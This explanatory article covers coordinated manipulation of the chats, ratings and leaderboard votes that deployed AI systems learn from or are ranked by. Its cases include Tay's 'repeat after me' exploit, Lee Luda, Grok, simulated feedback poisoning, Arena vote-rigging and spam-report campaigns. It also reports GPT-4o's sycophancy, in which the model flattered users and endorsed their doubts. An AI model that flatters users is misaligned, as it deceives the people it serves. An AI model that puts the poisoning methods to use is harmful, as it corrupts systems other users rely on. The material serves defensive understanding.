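# Coordinated manipulation of the public feedback that deployed AI systems learn from or are ranked by

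## How public feedback reaches a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that people outside the organization that built it can use, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or a bot with its own account on a social network. Most of its abilities come from training before release on material the developer selected, but many developers keep collecting signals from the public afterwards. Users' messages may become training text, and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings may shape the next version of the model. On some websites, their votes determine a model's place in a public ranking. A feedback channel is any route by which the public's messages, ratings or votes change what an AI system does or how it ranks.

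Developers have good reasons to keep these channels open. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that paid annotators cost money and are limited in number. Feedback from ordinary users should also more closely reflect what ordinary users want. But a channel open to everyone is also open to people who want to manipulate the system. In coordinated manipulation, several people, or one person using many accounts, send feedback to influence the system rather than to give an honest judgment. The simplest form is brigading, in which a group agrees to rate or vote the same way on the same target. A troll is a user who deliberately gives a system bad examples or false ratings, alone or with others.

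How much a coordinated group can influence a system depends on the feedback channel. In some channels, users control the whole signal, while in others the operator (the company that runs the system) controls most of it. Channels also differ in how long a false signal takes to affect the system and how long it stays there.

### Conversation

When feedback arrives as a message to the system, the user writes all of it and the operator controls what happens to it next. A bot may repeat the message or keep it as context until the conversation ends. The operator may also store the message and train on it later, which can affect the answers other people get.

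Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, seems to have done more than one of these. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), users got some of its offensive tweets by asking it to repeat what they had written, while others were the bot's own. Repetition takes effect in seconds, involves no learning, and is quick to stop. Microsoft deactivated the bot within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay* article.

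Feedback takes longer to reach a system through training on conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats or, by default, on those of business customers, and it takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data it does use. A planted message can therefore affect other users only if it survives whatever selection the developer applies, and only once a new version of the model comes out, which may be weeks or months later. Removing its influence is also harder than deleting a tweet, because the operator usually has to go back to an older version of the model or do more training.

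### Ratings

Users have less control over the training data when they rate an answer than when they write the text themselves, because they choose the prompt and the rating but the model writes the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attack under this limit. The attacker cannot write a false sentence into the training data, so they must get the model to produce it and then reward it. This is feedback poisoning, in which an attacker gives false ratings so that a model later trained on them behaves as the attacker wants.

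When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy for the company's commercial products. Anthropic keeps the rated conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's and customer's IDs before using it. This separation is good for privacy, but it could make it harder afterwards to notice that many ratings came from one person.

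Some products collect feedback from users' ordinary actions, without a rating button. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accept or reject.

Preference tuning turns ratings into behavior by training a language model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. A model can give many different answers to the same prompt, some more probable than others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the developer presents a prompt, has the model write responses, scores them, and then adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores combine several measures, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the developer decides how much each one counts. Some developers train a second model to predict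 people's ratings and use its predictions as scores; others train on the ratings directly. Either way, changing the answer to one prompt also shifts the answers to similar prompts. Developers want this because nobody could rate every possible answer, but it also means that a false rating can affect a user who never saw the conversation it came from.

The operator decides how quickly feedback can affect a deployed model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly the year after its release in May 2024, so a false rating might have waited a couple of months before it could affect the model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a much faster process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model Composer into training signals and ships a new version as often as every five hours, after each version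 passes a set of tests. The signal is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches of it to make progress, which presumably dilutes the influence of a handful of hostile users, though Jackson and colleagues do not report testing the process against an organized group.

The best-documented timeline for undoing such damage comes from a case without an attacker. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o that included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. By Sunday OpenAI had recognized that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thinks the ratings and other changes in the update combined to cause the problem.

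Five days is quick, but this fault showed up in ordinary conversations all over the world. A false claim about an obscure company would be harder to notice. OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users before release, partly by looking at their thumbs ratings and preferences, and those users liked it. A test that relies on the same kind of feedback as the training can miss the same error.

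### Votes

The third channel changes a model's reputation, not the model itself. Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, is a public site where users compare models in "battles". In each battle, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models picked by the site, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like, but only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking.

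Voters choose the prompt and the verdict, but not which models compete. Anyone who wants to promote a particular model has to wait for it to appear and then recognize it from its prose. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, publicly available models typically have equal chances of selection, though new or leading models appear more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it enters the ranking. Arena then computes each model's Bradley-Terry score, which estimates its strength from all the battles together. Arena says it has gathered over 82 million votes in total, but a group's size matters relative to the votes on the model it targets, which may number only in the low thousands if the model is new.

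A false vote affects the ranking when Arena next recalculates it. This is the easiest kind of false signal to remove, because the operator can drop the vote and recalculate, but the operator must first be able to tell which votes are bad. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records examples of Arena dropping votes. In September 2025 Arena added a filter that discards votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In July 2026 it restricted one model's scores on four leaderboards to votes from July 1 onward, without stating a reason. This channel also connects to the other two, because when Arena tests an unreleased model, it shares conversation data with the company behind it to help improve the model.

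### What looks like manipulation but isn't

Someone who likes curt answers when most people like warm ones will consistently and sincerely rate against the majority. In the data, these ratings can look just like trolling, since the difference lies in the person's motive. When Ju and colleagues ran their filters for detecting trolls on simulated data that contained none, most of the filters still removed some helpful users' examples and made the resulting system slightly worse.

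Sincere feedback can also teach a model bad behavior. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a case from real chat logs in which a user responded positively after the model gave in to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its safety rules. The user may well have been pleased, and the feedback involved no coordination, but training on it would still be a mistake.

People also give poor feedback through carelessness, when they misread, click the wrong button or type nonsense. Ju and colleagues report that crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality in a sample of conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public. The crowdworkers judged 42% of these, or about 13% of all messages in the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. The rest were poor for other reasons, such as being off-topic or nonsensical. Operators receive messages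 like these even without coordinated manipulation.

Provoking one bad answer from an AI system is easily confused with changing the system. A user who tricks a chatbot into saying something outrageous and posts a screenshot embarrasses the company, but the next user gets the same model as before. The distinction is a little less clear for the tweets Tay repeated, because the bot published them to everyone. Data poisoning changes the model itself. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as manipulating a model's behavior by inserting malicious training samples, and assumes the attacker has access to the training set. Feedback poisoning aims to manipulate the model's behavior without that access.

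But a provoked answer can be the first half of a poisoning attack. In the simplest version that Hillel and colleagues simulate, the attacker asks the model to pick at random between two sentences, one saying that an invented animal exists and one denying it, and gives a thumbs-up when the model picks the false one. The false answer alone affects only the attacker's conversation, but if the developer trains on the rating, the model may later tell other users that the animal exists.

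### Why agreement matters

Suppose 900 people honestly compare two answers, A and B. A is somewhat better and wins 495 to 405, a lead of 90. If 100 more people click without reading, their votes will split about evenly, typically changing the lead by 10 or so, and A will still win. If those 100 people have instead agreed to choose B every time, B will win 505 to 495.

The gap between the effects of coordinated and random clicks widens as the number of clicks grows. The net effect of *n* random clicks grows roughly with the square root of *n*, while the net effect of *n* clicks in the same direction is *n*. With 100 clicks, the net effect is about 10 if they are random and 100 if they are all in the same direction. With 10,000 clicks, it is about 100 if they are random and 10,000 if they are all in the same direction. Collecting more feedback therefore shrinks random error as a share of the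 total, but it does not reduce the relative influence of a coordinated group that makes up a steady share of the users.

Careless voting isn't perfectly random, and its errors can favor one side even when voters haven't coordinated. In May 2026, Arena reported that voters in one type of battle favored whichever model appeared on the left, and it added a correction.

A simulation by Ju and colleagues is consistent with this but doesn't quite prove it. They trained a small system to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. When all the users were helpful, the system's error rate was 4%. It rose to 16% when half the users carelessly attached random labels, and to 31% when half were trolls who mostly gave the opposite of the right label. But a random label is correct half the time by chance, so the trolls also supplied twice as many wrong labels, and the experiment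 can't separate the effect of the errors' direction from the effect of their number.

### Recorded episodes and simulated attacks

Below, "recorded" and "simulated" describe the two kinds of evidence on coordinated manipulation. A recorded episode happened to a system in public use, as with Tay. In a simulation, researchers attack a copy or a model of the system. Hillel and colleagues trained fairly small language models on a mixture of ordinary and false ratings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated the cost of an attack on an offline version of Chatbot Arena, whose operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempts.

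Most of the numbers come from simulations, where researchers choose how many false signals to add and may leave out defenses that a live service runs. The recorded cases are real, but they lean toward attacks conspicuous enough for outsiders to notice. A patient group clicking thumbs-up on false answers would leave very little for anyone outside the company to see.

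## Microsoft's Tay and other chatbots that took in public messages

Tay is the case people most often cite as proof that the public can corrupt a chatbot. Microsoft put it online on March 23, 2016, and took it down that night. There is good evidence that trolls got Tay to post racist tweets, but much less evidence that they taught it anything. The usual account, however, is that trolls taught the bot racism and it then spread what it had learned.

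### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft described Tay as an experiment in "conversational understanding" aimed at Americans between 18 and 24, who could chat with it on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. According to the company's account, relayed by the blogger Hobson, the team built Tay mainly from anonymized and filtered public data, and a staff that included improvisational comedians wrote some of the material. Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

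Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, wrote afterwards that before Tay's release his team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested the bot "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". This testing seems to have focused more on whether people would enjoy the bot than on whether they could break it. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, which draws on sources at Microsoft, reports that Tay had some filters for vulgarity but no safeguards against people who set out to corrupt it.

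Such people turned up on the first day, when users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan with a reputation for trolling, opened a thread about Tay soon after the launch. Their posts show about six hours of fairly aimless provocation before someone found that Tay would repeat a user's words when told "repeat after me". Users posted instructions on the board within minutes. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, cite a reporter who found people on 4chan and a similar forum, 8chan, sharing the trick along with screenshots of their private chats with Tay.

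BuzzFeed News shows a user trying to draw an anti-Semitic remark from Tay and getting a noncommittal reply. The user then switched to "repeat after me" and got the remark. Others used pictures of Hitler to exploit a game in which Tay circled a face in a picture and put a message over it.

The figures usually given for Tay's first run, 16 hours and 96,000 tweets, hold up fairly well. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) puts the first tweet at 1:14 p.m. without naming a time zone. TechCabal is a Nigerian site, and 1:14 p.m. in Lagos was 8:14 a.m. in New York. The tweet's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, gives the same minute. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), which dates its updates in Eastern time, puts Tay's sign-off just past midnight, a little over 16 hours after the first tweet.

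The Verge also reported more than 96,000 tweets, in an article from the morning after the launch. Neff and Nagy give about 93,000 as of the end of April. Their figure may be lower because Microsoft had deleted many offensive tweets by then. By either count, Tay was posting about 100 tweets a minute.

Lee apologized on Friday, March 25. According to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), he wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" and would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which he called a "critical oversight" by Microsoft but did not specify.

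Tay returned to Twitter five days later. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, reports that the bot got stuck in a loop, telling itself and several other accounts several times a second that they were too fast. The tweets filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft said it had switched the bot on by accident during testing, and took it offline again.

On the day Tay returned, Meyer reported a tweet about smoking drugs in front of the police, but none of the earlier racism and misogyny. The loop looks like an ordinary software fault, and no troll was needed to trigger it. Some later accounts get the return wrong, including *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019), which describes it as the launch of a renewed Tay that soon behaved even worse than the first.

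### Where the offensive tweets came from

An offensive tweet by Tay has three plausible origins. The bot could have repeated a user's words on command, reused a phrase picked up from one user in a reply to another, or composed something offensive without being asked to, perhaps from the material Microsoft had supplied. Only the reuse of learned phrases would mean that users had changed the system.

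There is strong evidence that Tay echoed users. The Verge searched through Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied from users, and the Washington Post and BuzzFeed News reported much the same. None of them published a count. According to the Washington Post, Tay seemed able to repeat almost anything. Presumably the filters applied to what Tay composed but not to what it repeated, which would explain why it could sidestep a question about Jews and then post an anti-Semitic sentence on request.

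A single user could make Tay echo a statement with one message. More users could only produce more echoes, and the message boards contributed by publicizing the trick. A rating or a vote, by contrast, has little effect unless others agree with it.

The evidence that Tay reused what users told it is weaker than the retellings suggest. Most of it describes how Tay was supposed to work. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) describes a bot that analyzed and incorporated the language of tweets people sent it. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, writes that Tay drew on users' racist remarks when it responded to other people. BuzzFeed News also claims that Tay absorbed the abuse, but its examples come from the repeating and picture games.

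To demonstrate reuse, someone would have to trace a phrase from one user's message to a later reply to somebody else, and rule out that the phrase was already in Microsoft's data. None of these reports does that. The developer of a much smaller chatbot wrote on a programmers' forum that his bot had turned racist a day or two after he activated it, and that he had used his logs to trace the change to one particularly hostile user. This is only an anecdote, but unlike the reports on Tay, it is based on the bot's logs.

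It was technically possible for Tay to learn quickly. According to Neff and Nagy, Tay and its Chinese relative XiaoIce stored example conversations and searched them to rank possible replies. Such a system could repeat a user's phrase as soon as the operator added it to the store, without retraining. Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether it was adding new tweets to the store during those 16 hours.

Tay also posted a few well-documented tweets that nobody seems to have tried to elicit. During an otherwise unremarkable chat, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." On launch day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay for failing to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, and Tay replied with a remark about rape.

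Tay also contradicted itself. The Verge found that within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also said it loved feminism. It praised Caitlyn Jenner in one tweet and insulted her in another, and neither tweet was made on command. If a campaign had taught Tay its views, the replies might have leaned more consistently one way. They look more like the output of a program that combines phrases from many sources without understanding them. But those sources could have included recent tweets from trolls, so the contradictions don't rule out that Tay learned from them.

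Microsoft's statements suggest different explanations for Tay's behavior. In the first, emailed to reporters on March 24, the company said that as Tay learned, some of its responses were inappropriate and reflected the kinds of interactions people were having with it, which suggests learning. In another, it referred to users abusing Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like the misuse of a feature. Lee mentioned only a vulnerability in his apology.

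Microsoft never published a technical report that would settle whether users changed Tay. It also deleted tweets, so outsiders have had to work from screenshots, many of which lack the message that prompted the tweet. The Washington Post reported that another user had prompted a widely quoted tweet insulting the game developer Zoe Quinn, which reads like Tay's own invention without that context. Without the logs, nobody outside the company can say what share of the offensive tweets were echoes or how many accounts took part. Users may have changed Tay, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they did.

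### Attack or design failure?

Walker doubted Microsoft's claim that the attack was coordinated. He allowed that some of the trolls might have been working together, but thought Microsoft had mistaken a spontaneous subculture for a plot, since people don't need to coordinate to post silly things at a chatbot.

In the board threads, people openly shared a method and encouraged each other, which is enough to count as coordinated manipulation in the sense used here. But there is no sign of a plan or a division of labor, and BuzzFeed News describes others who noticed what was going on and joined in. A single person could make the exploit work, so Microsoft would have had a problem even without 4chan's involvement.

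Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) make the fullest case against Microsoft in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They argue that when ordinary software misbehaves, somebody can usually trace the error to the code and repair it, because the code is fixed at release. Software that learns keeps changing as it runs, so its developers can't be confident about what it will do next. Miller and colleagues conclude that such software always has the kind of vulnerability that Lee described. Microsoft may not have foreseen this particular attack, but it should have expected Tay to behave in ways it hadn't foreseen.

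Microsoft pulled Tay within a day, but Miller and colleagues consider this reactive and say it isn't clear whether the company acted because of the tweets or because of the outcry over them. They think people should have monitored Tay closely, at least for the first 24 hours. In their view, this would have kept every offensive tweet from the public and left the trolls unsure whether they had achieved anything.

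At 100 tweets a minute, eight or nine people working at once could have checked all of Tay's tweets before they went out, if each check took five seconds. This would have slowed the conversation and might have spoiled some of the fun, but Microsoft could have afforded it for a day.

Miller and colleagues also want developers to begin in a controlled setting with volunteers and regulate what goes into the system. They recommend that something like the review boards that oversee university research on human subjects examine any learning system that deals with the public. They also say developers should be open about what they don't know, and should test and filter more than they would for other software. They cite Candid as a safer model. This social network's software learned to score users' posts as positive or negative and held back the worst, so it learned from public language without writing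 anything for the public to read. Meta later tried to have BlenderBot 3 learn from users while discounting the trolls among them.

This argument has a gap because it concerns software that learns, while the best-documented offensive tweets were echoes that a bot incapable of learning would also have posted. That hardly excuses Microsoft, which could have foreseen the result of letting strangers on Twitter dictate posts to its account without any theory of learning software. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI researcher Bryson (2016) writes that Microsoft should have known better because the state of the art was already of a higher standard, but she credits the company with owning its mistake.

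Neff and Nagy think it misleading to blame only Tay's users or only the technology. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two main reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim of human nastiness, and others as a sign of technology running out of control. They argue that neither view explains much, because a chatbot's behavior depends on both its design and how people imagine they can use it. Their method suits the question of how people perceived Tay, but they say they aren't trying to explain how or why the bot turned antisocial, so their study shouldn't count as independent evidence that users retrained it.

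News coverage tended to favor Microsoft's account. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues coded 56 news stories, in Spanish and English, from outlets widely read in Spain. The stories held Twitter users responsible in 40% of cases and Microsoft in 17%, and a third of them described an orchestrated attack. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues instead argue that users are responsible for the messages they wrote and everyone who interacted with Tay shares some responsibility for the result, but only Microsoft is accountable for what Tay posted.

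The two explanations seem compatible, since people deliberately abused Tay and Microsoft had released it with a flaw that made the abuse easy. But the term "coordinated attack" implies that Microsoft needed to detect a hostile group to defend Tay, although removing one feature would have prevented many of the worst tweets.

### The comparison with XiaoIce

Microsoft had some reason to be optimistic. Lee said the company hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China. By 2016, according to Neff and Nagy, XiaoIce had 20 million registered users, mainly on Weibo and WeChat, and had held more than 10 billion conversations. BuzzFeed News notes that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and had never seen anything like the Tay affair. If much the same technology worked for millions of people in China but failed within a day on Twitter, one possible explanation is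 that Twitter's users were the problem.

But the two cases differed in too many ways to single out the users as the cause. Neff and Nagy call the code functionally similar, though they don't claim it was identical, and they note that the Chinese networks were less public. This matters a lot for trolling, because a private chat gives a troll no audience, while Tay's replies on Twitter were public. XiaoIce may have had the same weaknesses but given people little reason to exploit them.

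Much of the evidence for XiaoIce's good record also comes from Microsoft. Neff and Nagy rely partly on articles by the head of XiaoIce's development team and by a director of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The team's head wrote that XiaoIce had entered a loop of learning and growing by itself and could only get better.

In August 2017, Reuters reported that the Chinese company Tencent had removed XiaoIce from the messaging service QQ after screenshots circulated in which the bot told a user that its dream was to go to America. Tencent didn't explain its decision, and there is no evidence that users had changed the bot or organized against it. Still, the episode suggests that XiaoIce, like Tay, could embarrass its operators once its answers reached a wider public, and that what counted as embarrassing depended on the country.

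### Lee Luda

In December 2020, the South Korean startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot on Facebook Messenger with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted around 750,000 users in about three weeks. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021 after it produced hateful remarks about lesbians, disabled people and Black people, and drew complaints that it was disclosing personal information.

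Some users had coordinated loosely, much as Tay's trolls did, by trading tips on a message board for getting sexual talk past Luda's filters. The tips helped them steer individual conversations. Scatter Lab said that Luda didn't learn directly from its chats with users. The company planned to train on those chats later, after human labelers had marked what was acceptable. If this is accurate, the trolls hadn't changed the system by the time it went offline.

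When Luda was live, it picked its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had developed Luda using some 9.4 billion sentences from KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app, taken from about 600,000 people who had used the company's other products. In April 2021, the commission fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won, then roughly $93,000, mostly over its handling of people's messages.

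The people whose messages shaped Luda were texting friends and partners, not trying to influence a chatbot. Prejudice in those messages could appear in Luda's replies without any troll having planted it, and the same may be true of some of the tweets that Tay produced unprompted. A filter against trolls would not have helped, because the original writers were sincere.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who tag its account on X (formerly Twitter). On July 8, 2025, it posted anti-Semitic remarks, praised Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the account's replies that afternoon, Pacific time, and published an apology and an explanation on July 12.

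According to xAI, the cause was an update to the code that feeds the bot, not a change to the language model. For about 16 hours, the update added old instructions to Grok's prompt. These included directions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said these instructions made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have declined.

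On this account, users' posts worked as context. A hateful post could influence Grok's replies in the same thread, but it didn't change the model, and the effect ended when xAI removed the instructions. X's terms also allow xAI to train its models on public posts, but xAI didn't blame training for what happened in July. xAI itself had changed the system, and users then steered the bot one answer at a time.

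Musk emphasized the users' role, writing that Grok had been too compliant with their prompts and too easy to manipulate. Some users were certainly trying to manipulate it. One of the most notorious exchanges began when a troll account celebrated the deaths of children in floods in Texas and users tagged Grok for its opinion. As screenshots spread, more people tried to get similar replies. But many people can attempt the same joke without coordinating, and xAI presented no evidence of an organized group.

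Outsiders could check more of this than they could with Tay, because xAI publishes Grok's main instructions. These show that a couple of days before the incident, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the line on July 8. xAI later blamed different instructions, which the faulty update had added separately. The public still has to rely mainly on the company's word that those instructions were the cause.

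## Rating buttons: how clicks enter training, and the campaigns on record

A thumbs-up has much less influence than the messages that made Tay repeat slurs, because it passes through several stages inside the developer's company, and the developer can discard it before it affects anyone else's answers. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of coordinated ratings changing a chatbot's training, but groups have sent false ratings to other automated systems. The best evidence of this comes from email.

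### From the click to the model

The process starts with a record of the rated conversation. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, this record includes the messages that led up to the answer. Anthropic also stores any custom style or preferences the user had set in its chatbot, Claude. The record therefore includes whatever instructions an attacker used to get a false answer. A person who read it could often spot the trick, but it may go unread.

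Most of the ratings OpenAI can train on probably come from consumer accounts, because business customers have to opt in. In the Playground, a page where programmers try out OpenAI's models, an organization's members see a thumbs-down button only if the account's owner has turned on feedback sharing. A group that wanted to influence training would find it much easier to do so through ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

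The developer then selects which records to train on, and outsiders know very little about this stage. OpenAI says only that it "may" use a rated conversation. In its explanation for users, it doesn't give the share it uses or mention any check for false ratings or for accounts that rate in similar ways. Researchers have tested filters for bad raters, but their work doesn't show which ones OpenAI applies to ChatGPT's ratings.

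Next, the developer has to convert clicks into training data. A thumbs-up rates one answer, but preference tuning requires comparisons between answers. The developer can pair a liked answer with a disliked answer to the same prompt and train the model to prefer the liked one. Few users type exactly the same prompt, so this works best when the product shows two answers side by side. Another option is to train a separate model to predict ratings. It can score answers that nobody has rated, but its mistakes can also spread well beyond the conversations it learned from. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which method it used for GPT‑4o's thumbs ratings.

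As of spring 2025, OpenAI tested new models before release by running them through fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as math and coding, having its own experts chat with them, and checking their safety. Promising models then went to a small A/B test, which compared the ratings and behavior of users given the new model with those of users on the current one. The safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but more to track progress than to stop a release. A planted falsehood about an obscure subject might well have passed all of these tests.

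OpenAI doesn't tell users when their ratings might take effect. The company tested the many small changes in each GPT‑4o update separately before combining them, which mattered in April 2025.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two explanations of the update that made GPT‑4o flatter its users. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also wrote that it taught its models partly through thumbs ratings, as though this were normal practice. The longer account of May 2 calls the ratings signal an addition, so OpenAI may have used ratings in some form before and given them a more direct role in April, but it doesn't say so explicitly.

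In its May account, OpenAI also says that GPT‑4o's primary reward signal had been keeping sycophancy in check. It believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened that signal's influence. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably pushed the model further toward sycophancy.

Adding a useful signal can make training favor flattery, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while 50% of users approve of the honest answer and 90% approve of the flattering one. If the approval rate makes up a share *w* of the total score, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*. Training favors the flattering answer once *w* exceeds one-third, even though nobody has changed the primary signal or given a dishonest rating.

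The same example suggests that the success of a group of false raters would depend heavily on the developer's choice of *w*. Suppose the group approves of every flattering answer and rejects every honest one. If ratings make up 30% of the score, flattering answers score higher than honest ones once the group supplies more than a ninth of the ratings on these answers. At 20%, it needs to supply more than two-thirds. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for the real model.

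The tests missed the problem because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while and was researching related behavior, such as emotional reliance. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but several were more concerned about its tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against good test scores and an A/B test in which users seemed to like the model, and chose to launch. It later called this the wrong decision.

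None of this required coordinated ratings. OpenAI mentions no organized group in either account, and the people who clicked thumbs-up presumably liked the answers they got. Their preference for agreeable answers pushed many ratings in the same direction, which is part of what an agreement among raters does in a brigading campaign.

The case is good evidence that ratings can help change a model in very wide use, since ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. It is much weaker evidence of how much the ratings changed the model on their own. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and listed fresher data and changes to memory as other possible contributors. It hasn't published a comparison between the updated model and one trained with the same update but without the ratings signal.

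OpenAI could undo the update more easily than explain it because it still had the previous version. In the days before the rollback, the company had been monitoring user feedback along with other signals, so user feedback may have helped reveal the problem as well as contributing to it.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when its metrics looked good. These changes should help against misleading ratings, sincere or not. OpenAI also planned to let some users opt in to testing models before release. That could bring in more thoughtful criticism, but a group can volunteer for an opt-in test much more easily than it can get picked for a random one.

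### Spammers and the "not spam" button

Email providers have dealt with organized false feedback for much longer than chatbot developers have. When a provider mistakenly sends a message to the spam folder, the user can report it as "not spam", and the provider uses that report to correct its filter. A spammer with enough accounts can send spam to them and report it as "not spam" from each one.

In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of "not spam" votes at a large web mail provider. They found that spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts and vote that incoming spam was legitimate. The votes caused the filter to mislabel the spam, which let the spammers' servers send it for longer. This is probably the clearest recorded case of coordinated false feedback changing what an automated system did.

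Existing detection methods couldn't find these voters, so Ramachandran and colleagues built one that groups accounts by similarity. It flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. They report that it was nearly ten times as effective as the clustering methods that providers could use to find spam bots. These results suggest that such campaigns can be very large and that a provider can easily overlook one, even with all the votes in its own database.

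Gmail faced the same tactic several years later. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defenses against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say how many accounts took part or whether any of the attempts succeeded.

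Gmail had some protection because it combined several classifiers, including a large linear model and a deep-learning one, with a system that tracked senders' reputations. Someone who skewed one of these would still have had to get past the others.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from any one user or small group. He also recommends comparing a newly trained filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and launching it only if it correctly handles a "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages. In April 2025, OpenAI's A/B test and fixed test prompts were rough equivalents of the last two measures, but they didn't help much because users liked the fault and none of the prompts tested for it. A golden set is easier to build for spam because developers have a fairly good idea what an attack will look like.

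The comparison between email spam and chatbot ratings has other limits. A spammer writes the message and controls its label, while someone rating a chatbot has to get the model to write the false answer. The spammer can use a test account to see right away whether a message reaches the inbox, and makes money from every message that gets through. Someone trying to change ChatGPT may wait months without knowing whether anyone used the ratings. The email cases show that people will manipulate feedback on a large scale when it is profitable, but it isn't obvious that it would be profitable with a chatbot.

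Some groups manipulate ratings without being paid. In 2017, according to Bursztein, 4chan users tried to lower the CNN app's ranking in Apple's and Google's app stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. Those ratings didn't train a chatbot, but users of the same forum had targeted the chatbot Tay a year earlier. They would probably be willing to misuse a thumbs-down button too.

### The protests over GPT‑4o

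Users who wanted GPT‑4o back had the strongest known motive to organize against a chatbot's developer. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it launched GPT‑5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 6 and 14. About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work and other tasks. Many users were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice.

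OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the protest within days, telling users on Reddit that the company would bring GPT‑4o back for paying subscribers. In the statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Altman added that OpenAI "will watch usage to determine how long to support it." The public complaints changed which model people could use, at least for a while, but they did not go through the rating buttons or change how OpenAI trained its models.

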